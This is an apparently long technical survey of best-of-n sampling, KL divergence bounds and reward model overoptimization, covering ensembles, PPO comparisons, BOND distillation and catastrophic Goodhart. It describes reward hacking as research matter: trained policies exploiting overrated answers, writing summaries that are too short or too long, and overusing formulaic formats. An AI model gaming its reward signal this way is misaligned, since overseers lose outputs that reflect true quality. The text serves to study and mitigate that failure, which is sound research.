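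The researchers combined the five scores in three ways. Mean optimization takes their average. Worst-case optimization takes the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

score = mean − c × variance

Suppose the five proxies give one answer scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give another answer 1.5. The first answer wins on the mean, by 2 to 1.5, because one proxy overrates it. The second wins on the lowest score, by 1.5 to 1. The second also wins with the disagreement penalty at c = 0.5, because the first answer's scores have a variance of 4, which lowers its total from 2 to 0.

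For best-of-n with 44-million-parameter proxies, mean, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted optimization all raised the final gold reward compared with a single proxy, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The gold reward never fell within the range tested under worst-case or uncertainty-weighted optimization, but it eventually fell under mean optimization when the labels were noisy.

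The comparison at n = 12,500 somewhat overstates the ensembles' advantage. With noisy labels, true quality under the single proxies had already peaked at a smaller n, so a developer who had stopped there would gain less by switching to an ensemble. The ensembles may also have only moved the peak beyond 8.4 nats, as halving β did in the example above, so the absence of a fall doesn't prove that they eliminated overoptimization.

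The effect also looks smaller when measured prompt by prompt. With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter proxies, the gold model preferred an ensemble's answer to a single proxy's about 58% of the time for every method of combining the scores. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, the rate was 74% for uncertainty-weighted optimization and 72% for the plain mean. At that size, penalizing uncertainty added little to the benefit of averaging.

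For PPO, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimization but did not prevent it on their own. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, stopped the fall in gold reward without a notable loss of performance. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the gold reward then ended up much lower. With the small penalty, the ensembles' results also stayed stable when training ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000.

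In the discussion of the original experiment, a reader asked whether ten proxies with 10 million parameters each would beat a single proxy with 100 million. Gao and colleagues tentatively guessed that a simple ensemble would do much worse. The replication doesn't settle this, because it compares ensembles with single proxies of the same size as one member. Ensembles did still help when the proxies were larger or had more data. Most of the benefit came with the first four members, and a fifth added little. Using an ensemble avoids pretraining a larger model, but every member has to score every answer.

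A shared starting point limits how much the members can differ. For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed. They turned each into five reward models, for a total of 25 per task and model size. The 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. For summarization at the largest size, their accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Under best-of-16, however, two reward models with different pretraining selected different answers more than half the time.

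Reward models that shared their pretraining with the one used for selection rated the selected responses higher than other reward models did, because they had inherited some of the same errors. Consistent with this, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles whose members had different pretraining held up better under optimization than ensembles of the kind used in the replication, and that both did better than single reward models.

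Neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking. The study used human preference data for two of its three tasks, and the reward models had learned some of the same errors from their data. Policies optimized for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those optimized for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants optimized for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. All members of an ensemble rated these outputs too highly, so a cautious scoring rule had no disagreement to penalize.

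## 2024–2025: The formula corrected to an upper bound

The experiments of 2020 to 2023 used the formula log n − (n − 1)/n to convert n into KL divergence from the reference model. In January 2024, Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula gives only an upper bound on this divergence. The gap is negligible for long, varied answers with finely graded scores, but the formula can overstate the divergence by several nats when answers are short or the score has only a few possible values.

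### The exact distribution of the selected answer

Beirami and colleagues begin with a model that works like a coin, the same case as the yes-or-no example from the first section. Best-of-n returns the worse answer with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the KL divergence from the reference model is

log 2 − h(1/2ⁿ), where h(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x).

At n = 4 this is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. At n = 16 it is 0.69 nats, and the formula gives 1.84. The formula keeps growing with n, while the true value stays below log 2.

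The same reasoning works for any number of answers. Let F(y) be the chance that an answer from the reference model scores no higher than y, and let F⁻(y) be the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers share a score, best-of-n returns y when all n draws score at most as high as y but not all of them score strictly lower. The probability of this is

F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

In the four-answer example from the first section, the correct and clear answer has a probability of 25%. Answers that score lower have a combined probability of 70%, so F⁻ is 0.70 and F is 0.95. Best-of-4 returns that answer with probability 0.95⁴ − 0.70⁴, or 57%. Repeating this for all four answers gives a KL divergence of 0.58 nats, a little less than the formula's 0.64.

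Nobody can calculate F exactly for a real language model, because that would require scoring every possible answer. The exact distribution is mainly useful for proving bounds.

### Why the formula never gives too low a value

On the line from 0 to 1, each answer takes up a stretch from a = F⁻(y) to b = F(y). The log n formula treats every point in the stretch as a separate outcome. Its integral over the stretch is

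∫ₐᵇ n vⁿ⁻¹ log(n vⁿ⁻¹) dv,

while the answer's actual contribution to the KL divergence is

(bⁿ − aⁿ) log [(bⁿ − aⁿ)/(b − a)].

Beirami and colleagues show that the first expression exceeds the second by bⁿ − aⁿ times another KL divergence, which compares the winning point's position within the stretch with a uniformly random position. Since a KL divergence is never negative, the formula never underestimates any answer's contribution, and summing the contributions proves the bound.

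The winning point is the farthest right of n points, so it tends to lie toward the right end of its stretch. The formula counts this tendency as movement away from the reference model, although the point's position within its stretch has no effect on the answer.

Mroueh proved the same bound in a different way that covers more cases. The proof uses the data processing inequality, by which applying the same procedure to two distributions can't increase the KL divergence between them. Mroueh starts with n random numbers from an exponential distribution. The KL divergence between the distribution of the largest and that of a single number is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. Converting these numbers to reward scores with an order-preserving function, and then converting the scores to answers, can't increase the divergence.

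Beirami and colleagues had assumed a finite set of answers with distinct scores. Mroueh's proof also covers continuous outputs, such as images from diffusion models, and answers with tied scores. For ties, it requires selection to preserve the relative frequencies of the tied answers, which random tie-breaking does. The formula is exact if every answer has a different score and no single score has positive probability.

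### Long answers and short answers

How far the formula overshoots depends on how often the model repeats itself. Beirami and colleagues prove that the gap is at most

2n(n − 1) Σ π_ref(y)².

The sum is the chance that two independent draws give the same answer. A set of n draws contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the bound is four times the expected number of matching pairs. If no answer has a probability above δ, the sum is at most δ and the gap is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For δ = one in a million and n = 64, the gap is at most about 0.008 nats, compared with the formula's value of 3.17 nats.

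The bound is very loose at larger n. With 100 equally likely answers and n = 10, it allows a gap of 1.8 nats between the formula and the exact divergence, which is more than the formula's entire value of 1.40. The actual gap is less than 0.001 nats. Beirami and colleagues also plotted the exact divergence for sets of 10 to 10,000 equally likely answers. It followed the formula closely while n was well below the number of answers and leveled off once n was about equal to it.

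If the top-scoring answer has probability ε under the reference model, the KL divergence of best-of-n from that model can't exceed log(1/ε), the divergence of a policy that always returns that answer. The formula increases without limit as n grows, so for large n the gap between it and the true divergence grows like log(nε). If the top answer appears in 10% of draws, for example, the formula gives 5.91 nats at n = 1,000, but the true value can't exceed 2.30.

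The formula is accurate for a summary or a page of advice at any practical n, provided the reward model gives different texts different scores. It fails for a yes-or-no answer, a number, a name or a short translation, and for any prompt to which the model nearly always gives the same wording.

### Scores that only pass or fail

Even long, varied answers don't help if the score itself is coarse. Many tasks in programming and mathematics have a checker that gives 1 to an answer that passes and 0 to one that fails. Suppose the reference model passes with probability p and best-of-n breaks ties at random. The chance that best-of-n returns a passing answer is then

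η = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

because it fails only when all n samples fail. Random tie-breaking leaves the relative frequencies within the passing answers unchanged, and the same is true of the failing answers. The only change is in the balance between the two groups, and the KL divergence is

η log(η/p) + (1 − η) log[(1 − η)/(1 − p)].

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), which studies models trained on their own selected solutions to mathematics problems, derives this expression as a lower bound. Sorting answers into correct and incorrect is a form of data processing, so the divergence between the full distributions is at least this large. The bound is exact when ties are broken at random.

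As n grows, η approaches 1 and the divergence approaches log(1/p). For p = 10%, this limit is 2.30 nats.

| n | Chance of returning a passing answer | KL divergence (nats) | Log n formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 34% | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.89 | 1.40 |
| 30 | 96% | 2.03 | 2.43 |
| 100 | 99.997% | 2.30 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 2.30 | 5.91 |

A model with pass rate p needs 1/p attempts on average to pass once, or 10 attempts if p is 10%. Samples far beyond that number take as much compute as the earlier ones but add almost no KL divergence. At a 10% pass rate, going from 100 to 1,000 samples adds less than 0.001 nats. On harder problems, the limit on KL divergence is higher and takes more samples to approach. At a 0.1% pass rate, the limit is 6.9 nats, but best-of-10 reaches only 0.014, because most sets of 10 contain no passing answer and a random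 choice among failures changes nothing. The formula gives 1.40 nats for best-of-10 at either pass rate.

The limit also restricts overoptimization. Suppose a set of software tests accepts some incorrect programs. With random tie-breaking, incorrect programs make up the same share of the passing programs returned at n = 1,000 as at n = 10. As long as passing programs are better on average than failing ones, a larger n can't lower the average quality. With a graded score, however, each increase in n shifts the selection further toward the highest scores, where the reward model may be least reliable.

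### Estimating the KL divergence of real answers

To replace the formula, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses one extra piece of information, the probability ε of the returned answer under the reference model. A developer can calculate this by adding up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, the words and word pieces in which the model writes. The estimate is

(1 − ε)ⁿ [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ) log[(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)/ε].

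The expression treats the returned answer as the best one the model could write. The second term treats this answer as a single stretch at the right end of the line and calculates its contribution exactly. The first term applies the reasoning behind the log n formula to all other answers. At n = 64, the estimate is 2.29 nats for an answer with a probability of 10% and 3.17 for one with a probability of one in a million, the same as the formula gives. Long answers usually have probabilities far below one in a million, so the estimator and the formula agree for them.

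If ε is the probability of the true top-scoring answer, the expression is a proven upper bound on the KL divergence. In practice the developer doesn't know which answer that is and has to use the probability of the one that best-of-n returned. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the resulting estimate is still, on average, at least as large as the true KL divergence. They found no exception in tens of thousands of randomly generated examples.

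They did prove that a simpler estimator never falls below the true value on average:

log[(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)/ε].

For long answers, the estimator overshoots by nearly one nat, giving about 4.16 nats at n = 64. Its average and the log n formula are both proven upper bounds, so a developer who wants a guarantee can use the smaller of the two.

A single estimate can be far off. It always lies between zero and the formula's value, so its standard deviation is at most half that value, or about 1.6 nats at n = 64. Averaging over 1,000 returned answers reduces the standard deviation to at most about 0.05 nats, but requires 64,000 samples.

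The estimates vary most when a rare answer has the top score. In one of the paper's examples, the best of five answers has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. With around 100 samples, the KL divergence is near log 4, or 1.4 nats, because best-of-n usually selects the best of the common answers and rarely the best overall. It climbs toward 9.2 nats as n grows past 10,000. In between, an estimate depends heavily on whether the rare answer appeared in the samples.

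Beirami and colleagues also tested the estimator on Gemma 2, a Google language model with 9 billion parameters. They hand-picked four prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, and used the answer's log-probability as the reward. They compared the estimator with the log n formula and with the proven bound, for which they estimated the top answer's probability from 100 samples. On the two prompts with the least varied answers, one of which was "What is the capital of France?", the estimator stayed very close to the proven bound, while the formula was already clearly too high at about n = 20. A second test rewarding short answers gave similar results.

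Both rewards favor answers that the model is likely to repeat. A learned reward model that gave higher scores to detailed explanations would probably select less common answers, which would make the formula more accurate. The tests show that the formula can fail at ordinary values of n, but they used only four hand-picked prompts, so they can't show how often this happens.

### Estimates from the scores alone

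Some developers can see the scores but not the probabilities of the answers. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, study an estimator that suits this case. Statisticians had already used it in importance sampling, a way of estimating averages under one distribution from samples of another. The paper proves new bounds on the estimator's average value and applies them to soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n samples at random and favors higher scores instead of always taking the top one. Sample i, with score rᵢ, has the selection probability

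qᵢ = e^(λrᵢ) / Σ e^(λrⱼ),

where the inverse temperature λ sets how strongly selection favors high scores. The estimate is

log n + Σ qᵢ log qᵢ.

If all the scores are equal, every qᵢ is 1/n and the estimate is zero. If one sample is almost certain to win, the estimate is close to log n. The estimate's average over many sets of n samples is never below the true KL divergence of soft best-of-n. This average is also at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, above the KL divergence of the tilted distribution, which soft best-of-n approaches as n grows. A numerical search suggests that the largest possible excess is about 0.15 nats.

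An earlier bound from *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) uses only n, λ and the range of possible rewards, so it gives the same value whether high-scoring answers are common or rare under the reference model. Phan and colleagues compared this bound with the estimator in a simulation with eight possible answers. The true divergence was much smaller when high-scoring answers were common, and the estimator followed this difference closely. In another set of simulations, averaging the estimator over 16 sets of samples was enough for a reliable upper estimate.

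For ordinary best-of-n, the limit of very large λ, the estimate becomes log(n/k), where k is the number of samples tied for the top score. Without ties this is log n, which is less accurate than the old formula, but with many ties the estimate is much more accurate. For the coin at n = 64, about half the samples share the top score, and the estimate averages 0.70 nats. The true value is 0.69, and the old formula gives 3.17.

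### Win rates when answers can tie

Ties also change the win rate. It equals n/(n + 1) when one of the n + 1 answers always has a strictly higher score than the rest. Beirami and colleagues prove that n/(n + 1) is an upper bound when ties count as half a win. If no answer has a probability above δ, the win rate is below this bound by at most (n − 1)δ/2. This condition is easier to meet than the one for KL divergence, because the possible error grows with n rather than with n².

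As n grows, the win rate approaches 1 − ε/2, where ε is again the probability of the top-scoring answer. For large n, best-of-n almost always returns that answer, and the reference model matches it with probability ε. A tie counts as half a win, so the coin's win rate can't exceed 75%. With a pass-or-fail score and a 10% pass rate, the limit is 95%, because all passing answers tie.

Ties thus reduce both the win rate of best-of-n and its KL divergence. The coin needs nearly 0.69 nats to approach a win rate of 75%, while best-of-3 without ties reaches 75% with 0.43 nats. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that, for any reference model, best-of-n never achieves a higher win rate than it would without ties at the same KL divergence.

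Published curves that plotted measured win rates against the formula's KL divergence made best-of-n look slightly worse than it was, which matters when comparing it with reinforcement learning.

### Other measures of distance

Mroueh's proof works for any measure of distance that data processing can't increase, and KL divergence is only one of these. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of answers, and it ranges from 0 to 1. For best-of-n it is at most

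n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)).

KL divergence isn't symmetric, so swapping the two policies gives another measure. The swapped version averages over the reference model's answers instead of the selected ones, and it is at most n − 1 − log n. The Rényi divergences form a family with an order α, and they equal KL divergence in the limit α = 1. Higher orders give more weight to answers that selection makes much more likely. Their bound is

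[1/(α − 1)] log[n^α / (α(n − 1) + 1)].

| n | KL divergence | Rényi divergence, order 2 | Total variation | KL divergence, policies swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 1.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.11 | 0.78 | 12.2 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 3.47 | 0.92 | 58.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 6.22 | 0.99 | 992 |

All of these values are upper bounds, and they are exact under the same conditions as the log n formula. Total variation is nearly at its maximum by n = 64. The swapped KL divergence grows almost in proportion to n, because it is large whenever best-of-n makes ordinary answers extremely rare. For the coin at n = 64 it is 21.5 nats, although the usual KL divergence levels off at much smaller n. The swapped divergence keeps growing because each extra sample makes the worse answer rarer, even though this has little effect on the answers users receive.

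Mroueh uses total variation to bound the damage from a flawed reward model. If the proxy reward differs from the true reward by at most e on every answer, the errors can change the gain from best-of-n by at most 2e times the total variation. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the change is at most 2e, however large n becomes. The guarantee is strong only if e is small, and a single answer that the reward model badly overrates, however unusual, makes e large.

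### Sampling until the score is high enough

Instead of fixing n, a developer can keep drawing answers until one reaches a chosen score. If the reference model reaches that score with probability w, this takes 1/w draws on average. Every acceptable answer becomes 1/w times as likely as before and every other answer becomes impossible, so the KL divergence is exactly

log(1/w).

This result holds even when scores tie. With a pass-or-fail score, the method always returns a passing answer, and its KL divergence is log(1/p), the limit that best-of-n approaches as n grows.

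*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that accepting and rejecting draws produces the policy with the lowest KL divergence from the reference model among all policies whose answers always meet the requirement. A policy trained to always meet the requirement can therefore at best match that divergence.

A developer can estimate the divergence by counting draws. Beirami and colleagues show that if the method accepts draw number M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) equals log(1/w) on average. The estimate is zero if the method accepts the first draw and 2.08 nats if it accepts the fifth.

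They also find that the threshold method's win rate against the reference model is 1 − w/2. Without ties, best-of-64 has a win rate of 98.5% and a KL divergence of 3.17 nats. A threshold with the same win rate needs 32.5 draws on average, but its KL divergence is 3.48 nats. In general, the threshold method reaches the same win rate with about half as many samples, but for large n it uses about 0.3 nats more, so it is the better choice when compute is the tighter constraint, and best-of-n is better when KL divergence is.

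However, the number of draws varies widely around the average. In this example, about one request in 100 would need more than 147 draws. A fixed score is also much harder to reach on some prompts than on others, while best-of-n always draws n samples.

A strict threshold also rules out every answer below it. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), which uses rejection sampling to filter out toxic text, analyzes a softer rule that gives every text at least a small chance of acceptance. If that chance is at least 1%, filtering makes any text at most 100 times less likely. The model's total loss on a document, the negative log of the document's probability, then rises by at most log 100, or 4.6 nats. For a 100-token document, this is 0.046 nats per token.

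### Selecting in blocks

A developer can also apply best-of-n several times within one answer. The model writes n versions of the next block of text, a scoring model picks one, and the model continues from there. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of this blockwise method is at most the log n formula times the average number of blocks.

With 10 blocks and n = 4, the bound is 6.4 nats. By the formula, best-of-n on whole answers would need nearly 1,600 samples to reach the same value, while the blockwise method generates only about as much text as four answers. The number of samples is therefore a reliable measure of optimization only when combined with how often selection takes place.

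## 2024–2026: Best-of-n and reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence

In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to overoptimize. From 2024 on, several theoretical papers proved that best-of-n is almost the same as an ideal form of reinforcement learning. These proofs are compatible with the 2022 finding because they describe the best policy that training could find, often for a reward based on ranks, while PPO works with the raw scores and doesn't find the best policy.

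### The ideal policy at the same KL divergence

If no answers tie, a policy's win rate against the reference model equals the average proxy percentile of its answers, because an answer at 0.8 beats 80% of the reference model's answers. Best-of-4 has an average percentile of 0.8 and a KL divergence of 0.636 nats.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, asked how much higher the win rate could be at the same KL divergence. This is ordinary KL-penalized reinforcement learning with the percentile u as the reward, so the best policy is a tilted distribution. Its density ratio is

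c e^(cu) / (e^c − 1),

where a larger c means stronger optimization. The average percentile m and the KL divergence are

m = 1/(1 − e^−c) − 1/c, KL = cm − log[(e^c − 1)/c].

At c = 4.8, the average percentile is 0.8 and the KL divergence is 0.617 nats. The KL divergence of best-of-4 is therefore only 0.019 nats above the minimum for its win rate.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate of best-of-n | Highest possible win rate |
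|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.67% | 67.59% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.00% | 80.40% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 88.89% | 88.97% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.12% | 94.13% |

The gap is largest at n = 2, at less than one percentage point. But these wins are measured by proxy reward, and Sriraman and Block, who also study win rates, stress that best-of-n remains vulnerable to reward hacking.

With a slightly different reward, the match is exact. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025), in *BOND*, use the logarithm of the percentile as the reward and 1/(n − 1) as the penalty coefficient. The tilted distribution then has a density ratio proportional to

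e^((n−1) log u) = uⁿ⁻¹,

which is best-of-n. The logarithm makes avoiding bad answers more important than finding excellent ones. Moving from the 10th to the 20th percentile adds 0.69 to this reward, while moving from the 90th to the 100th adds only 0.11. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes best-of-n more robust to reward hacking than standard reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning normally maximizes the average score, and by that measure best-of-n is a little less efficient than the ideal policy. If scores follow a normal distribution, the ideal policy at a KL divergence of K nats raises the average score by √(2K) standard deviations. Best-of-100 has a KL divergence of 3.62 nats and raises the average by 2.51 standard deviations, while the ideal policy raises it by 2.69 at the same divergence. Best-of-n achieves 92% of the possible gain at n = 10 and 94% at n = 1,000.

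*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) gives an approximate conversion from n to the penalty coefficient β of the matching tilted distribution, under assumptions it calls strong. To leading order, β is σ/√(2 log n), where σ measures the spread of the rewards. Increasing n from 100 to 10,000 lowers β by only 29%.

An exact match on raw scores is rare. According to *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, it requires that scores have a maximum and fall below it by exponentially distributed amounts. If the average shortfall is s, best-of-n equals the tilted distribution with β = s/(n − 1). A language model's answers are discrete, so the match can only be approximate, but the error can be tiny. With 100 equally likely answers, scores of this shape and n = 10, the KL divergence between the two policies is about 0.000016 nats.

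### Long answers and very large n

In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024), Yang, Salamatian and colleagues wanted to explain why best-of-n often matched or beat more complicated methods in experiments, including those of Mudgal and colleagues on controlled decoding. They studied a simplified language model that samples every token independently from the same distribution, with a reward that adds up a fixed score for each token.

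Suppose an answer has m tokens and n = e^(mδ), which allows about δ nats per token. Nearly every mix of tokens within δ nats of the reference model's usual mix will appear among the samples, and mixes farther away almost certainly won't. Best-of-n then returns the highest-scoring mix within δ nats, which is also what the ideal policy is optimized to produce. Yang and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between best-of-n and the ideal policy, divided by m, goes to zero as answers get longer.

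In an example with 10-token answers and three possible tokens, best-of-3 produced almost the same average mix of tokens as the ideal policy. In a test with randomly generated distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes, the KL divergence between best-of-n and the ideal policy never exceeded 0.01 nats for n up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 outcomes, the divergence stayed below 0.5 nats.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* removes the proof's least realistic assumption by extending it to models in which each token depends on a limited number of earlier ones. The reward must still be a sum of local scores, so the theorem doesn't cover a reward model that scores whether a whole argument makes sense.

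The required number of samples is also a problem because it grows exponentially with answer length at a fixed KL divergence per token. At 0.05 nats per token, a 100-token answer needs about 150 samples, while a 1,000-token answer needs about 5 × 10²¹. If n stays fixed as answers grow, the KL divergence per token goes to zero anyway, so the theorem is not very informative. The total KL divergence between the policies can also keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than the answer's length.

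Mroueh gives a bound for finite n. If all rewards lie between −M and M and n = e^K, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the ideal policy with K nats is at most

√(2π) (M/β)(e^(2M/β) − 1) / √n.

The bound does not shrink to zero as n grows, despite the division by √n, because β has to fall. A tilted distribution with rewards in this range can't have a KL divergence above 2M/β, so e^(2M/β) is at least n and the bound is at least 1.25 log n × (n − 1)/√n. At n = 64, that is 41 nats, which is far too loose to show that the two policies are close.

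Another result from Yang and colleagues is more useful in practice. If a policy has no more KL divergence than the ideal policy and its average proxy reward is within ε of the ideal policy's, then its KL divergence from the ideal policy is at most ε/β. With β = 1 and ε = 0.02, the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of answers differ by at most 10 percentage points. Two methods this close to the ideal policy must return similar answers, so they overoptimize to a similar degree. If best-of-n and PPO give very different true rewards at the same KL divergence, at least one of them is far from the ideal policy.

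### Where training spends extra KL divergence

Ideal reinforcement learning is slightly more efficient than best-of-n, so PPO's heavy use of KL divergence must come from the way training moves the model. The KL divergence of any policy splits into two parts:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = KL between the score distributions + average KL among answers with the same score.

Best-of-n with random tie-breaking has only the first part, because it treats answers with equal scores alike. The tilted distribution also has only the first part, while a trained policy usually has both. If PPO has moved a model by 10 nats and the change in scores accounts for 3, the other 7 come from changes among answers with equal scores. Some of these changes may be harmless, but others may lower the true reward.

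Best-of-n distillation (BOND) offers evidence about this overhead. Sessa and colleagues train a model to imitate best-of-n, so that a single draw gives a similar answer. Their loss combines the KL divergences in both directions. One penalizes the model for missing answers that best-of-n would return, and the other for writing answers that best-of-n would rarely return.

BOND trains the policy in small steps. Applying best-of-2 to a model that already imitates best-of-2 gives best-of-4, and ten rounds of best-of-2 give best-of-1,024. The practical algorithm, J-BOND, draws one answer from the current policy and two from an older version, the anchor. It trains the policy to imitate the better anchor answer and penalizes the policy's own answer by log 16 if it scores below both anchor answers. An answer of median quality scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is log 2,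 which matches its log percentile reward of −log 2.

The researchers trained Gemma 7B to imitate best-of-2 sampling from an anchor policy and compared two ways of updating that anchor. One run replaced the anchor with the current policy every 50 steps, and the other moved it a little at every step. The proxy reward rose equally fast in both runs, but the gradual updates produced significantly less KL divergence. Since both runs used best-of-2, the difference came from how the anchor was updated during training.

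J-BOND also reached a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence than REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO, at all four penalty strengths tested, from 0.001 to 1. The comparison used the reward model's scores, so it does not show that J-BOND overoptimized less. However, Sessa and colleagues report better results for J-BOND in side-by-side comparisons and on public benchmarks, which suggests that part of the gain in reward reflected better responses.

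*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* trains toward the same target but uses only the KL divergence that penalizes answers best-of-n would rarely return. In Sessa and colleagues' tests on news summaries, using both divergences kept the policy closer to best-of-n overall.

Distillation removes the need to draw many samples per prompt, which normally keeps n small. Twenty rounds of perfect best-of-2 distillation would match best-of-n with about a million samples, a KL divergence of 12.9 nats. A developer could never draw that many samples for every prompt, but could train for twenty rounds and overoptimize against the reward model along the way.

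### Ranks, scores and the limit on the density ratio

The results showing that best-of-n is nearly optimal for win rate use percentiles, but reinforcement learning usually maximizes raw scores. This difference matters when the reward model badly overrates an answer, even if training works perfectly.

In the four-answer example from the first section, the reward model seriously overrates one wrong answer. Best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.58 nats in this example, and a tilted distribution can have the same divergence.

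| Policy at 0.58 nats | Chance of the overrated answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4, overrated answer scored 9 | 19% | 5.90 |
| Best-of-4, overrated answer scored 20 | 19% | 5.90 |
| Tilted distribution, overrated answer scored 9 | 27% | 5.17 |
| Tilted distribution, overrated answer scored 20 | 40% | 3.63 |

When the score of the overrated answer rises from 9 to 20, best-of-4 doesn't change, because the order of the answers is the same. The tilted distribution shifts more probability to that answer, and its average true reward ends up below the reference model's 4.35. Equal KL divergence therefore doesn't guarantee equal overoptimization, even between best-of-n and an ideal policy.

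Ignoring the size of the scores can also be a disadvantage. If the answer with a score of 20 really were that good, the tilted distribution would do better than best-of-4 because it returns that answer more often.

The difference is much larger for rare answers. Suppose the reference model writes an overrated answer once in a million draws. A trained policy that writes it 10% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, has a KL divergence of

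0.1 × log(0.1/0.000001) + 0.9 × log 0.9 = 1.06 nats.

Best-of-7 has a KL divergence of up to 1.09 nats and returns the overrated answer at most 7 times in a million. A trained policy with nearly the same KL divergence can return it 10% of the time, which is more than 14,000 times as often. To reach 10%, best-of-n would need about 105,000 samples and a KL divergence of up to 10.6 nats.

Best-of-n avoids this because selection can't make any answer more than n times as likely. The ideal policy for win rates has a similar limit. At c = 4.8, its density ratio is at most 4.84, compared with 4 for best-of-4. Optimizing raw scores has no such limit, because a large enough score can raise an answer's probability by almost any factor. Training on percentiles instead keeps much of the protection if it comes close to the ideal policy.

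The limit applies equally to good answers. If the reference model produces a correct proof once in a million attempts, best-of-7 will almost never return one, while successful training could make correct proofs common.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A trained policy can exploit a rare, overrated answer with less KL divergence if the answer's score is more extreme. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study this effect in the limit of extreme scores. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error and ask how often very large errors occur. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

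Suppose the reference model's answers score above t with probability 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. If a policy raises the probability of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%, the average score rises by about 15 points, at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference model. If the policy instead raises the probability of a score above one million to one in 100,000, the average rises by the same 15 points at a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, where the probability is e^−t, raising the probabilities of these scores to the same levels adds about 10 points in each case, at a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

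Kwa and colleagues prove in general that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference model, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the heavy tail comes from the proxy's error and the true reward has a light tail, such a policy achieves barely more true reward than the reference model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A KL penalty doesn't rule out these policies, because their KL divergence is so small, but the researchers note that training won't necessarily find them.

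Best-of-n can't produce such a policy at a small n, because it can't make rare answers common. But as n grows, heavy-tailed errors can cancel the benefit of best-of-n too. Kwa and colleagues also analyze a policy that accepts only answers with a proxy reward above a threshold. If errors are independent of true quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than true quality does, the average true reward of the accepted answers returns to the reference model's average as the threshold rises. This happens because a very high score nearly always means a large error.

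Best-of-n works like this policy with a random threshold. Given the second-highest of the n scores, and assuming no ties, the winner is a random reference answer that scores above it. The second-highest score rises as n grows, so under the same conditions the true reward of best-of-n also returns to its starting value. If the errors are independent and have tails that fall off fast enough, as normal errors do, and true quality has no upper limit, the true reward instead grows without bound.

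To see which case is more realistic, Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The scores were roughly normal, with no sign of a heavy tail. The results for random token strings were less clear. A sample of 16,000 chat texts is unlikely to include texts much rarer than one in 16,000, but neither is best-of-n with a few thousand samples, so the test is fairly informative for best-of-n.

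They also used an automated search to find token sequences with unusually high scores. The reference model gave the best one a probability of around e^−1340, so a policy that returned it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points. A KL penalty would therefore easily discourage its use.

These tests don't explain why gold reward falls, because light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't cause a fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true quality. In one of their examples, true quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model makes normal errors with a variance of 4 on answers within one standard deviation of the average, and no errors on the rest. The errors average zero at every level of quality and have light tails, but the highest scores still come from mediocre answers. With enough samples, best-of-n would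 return those answers and lose all of its gain.

### What the measurements leave out

Researchers usually calculate the KL divergence of best-of-n with the log n formula, which can overstate it. For a trained policy, they sample answers and average the logarithm of the density ratio, which can miss rare failures. The policy from the previous section that produces extreme scores with a probability of one in 100,000 will usually produce none in 1,000 samples, so its estimated KL divergence will be about zero and its estimated proxy reward will show no improvement.

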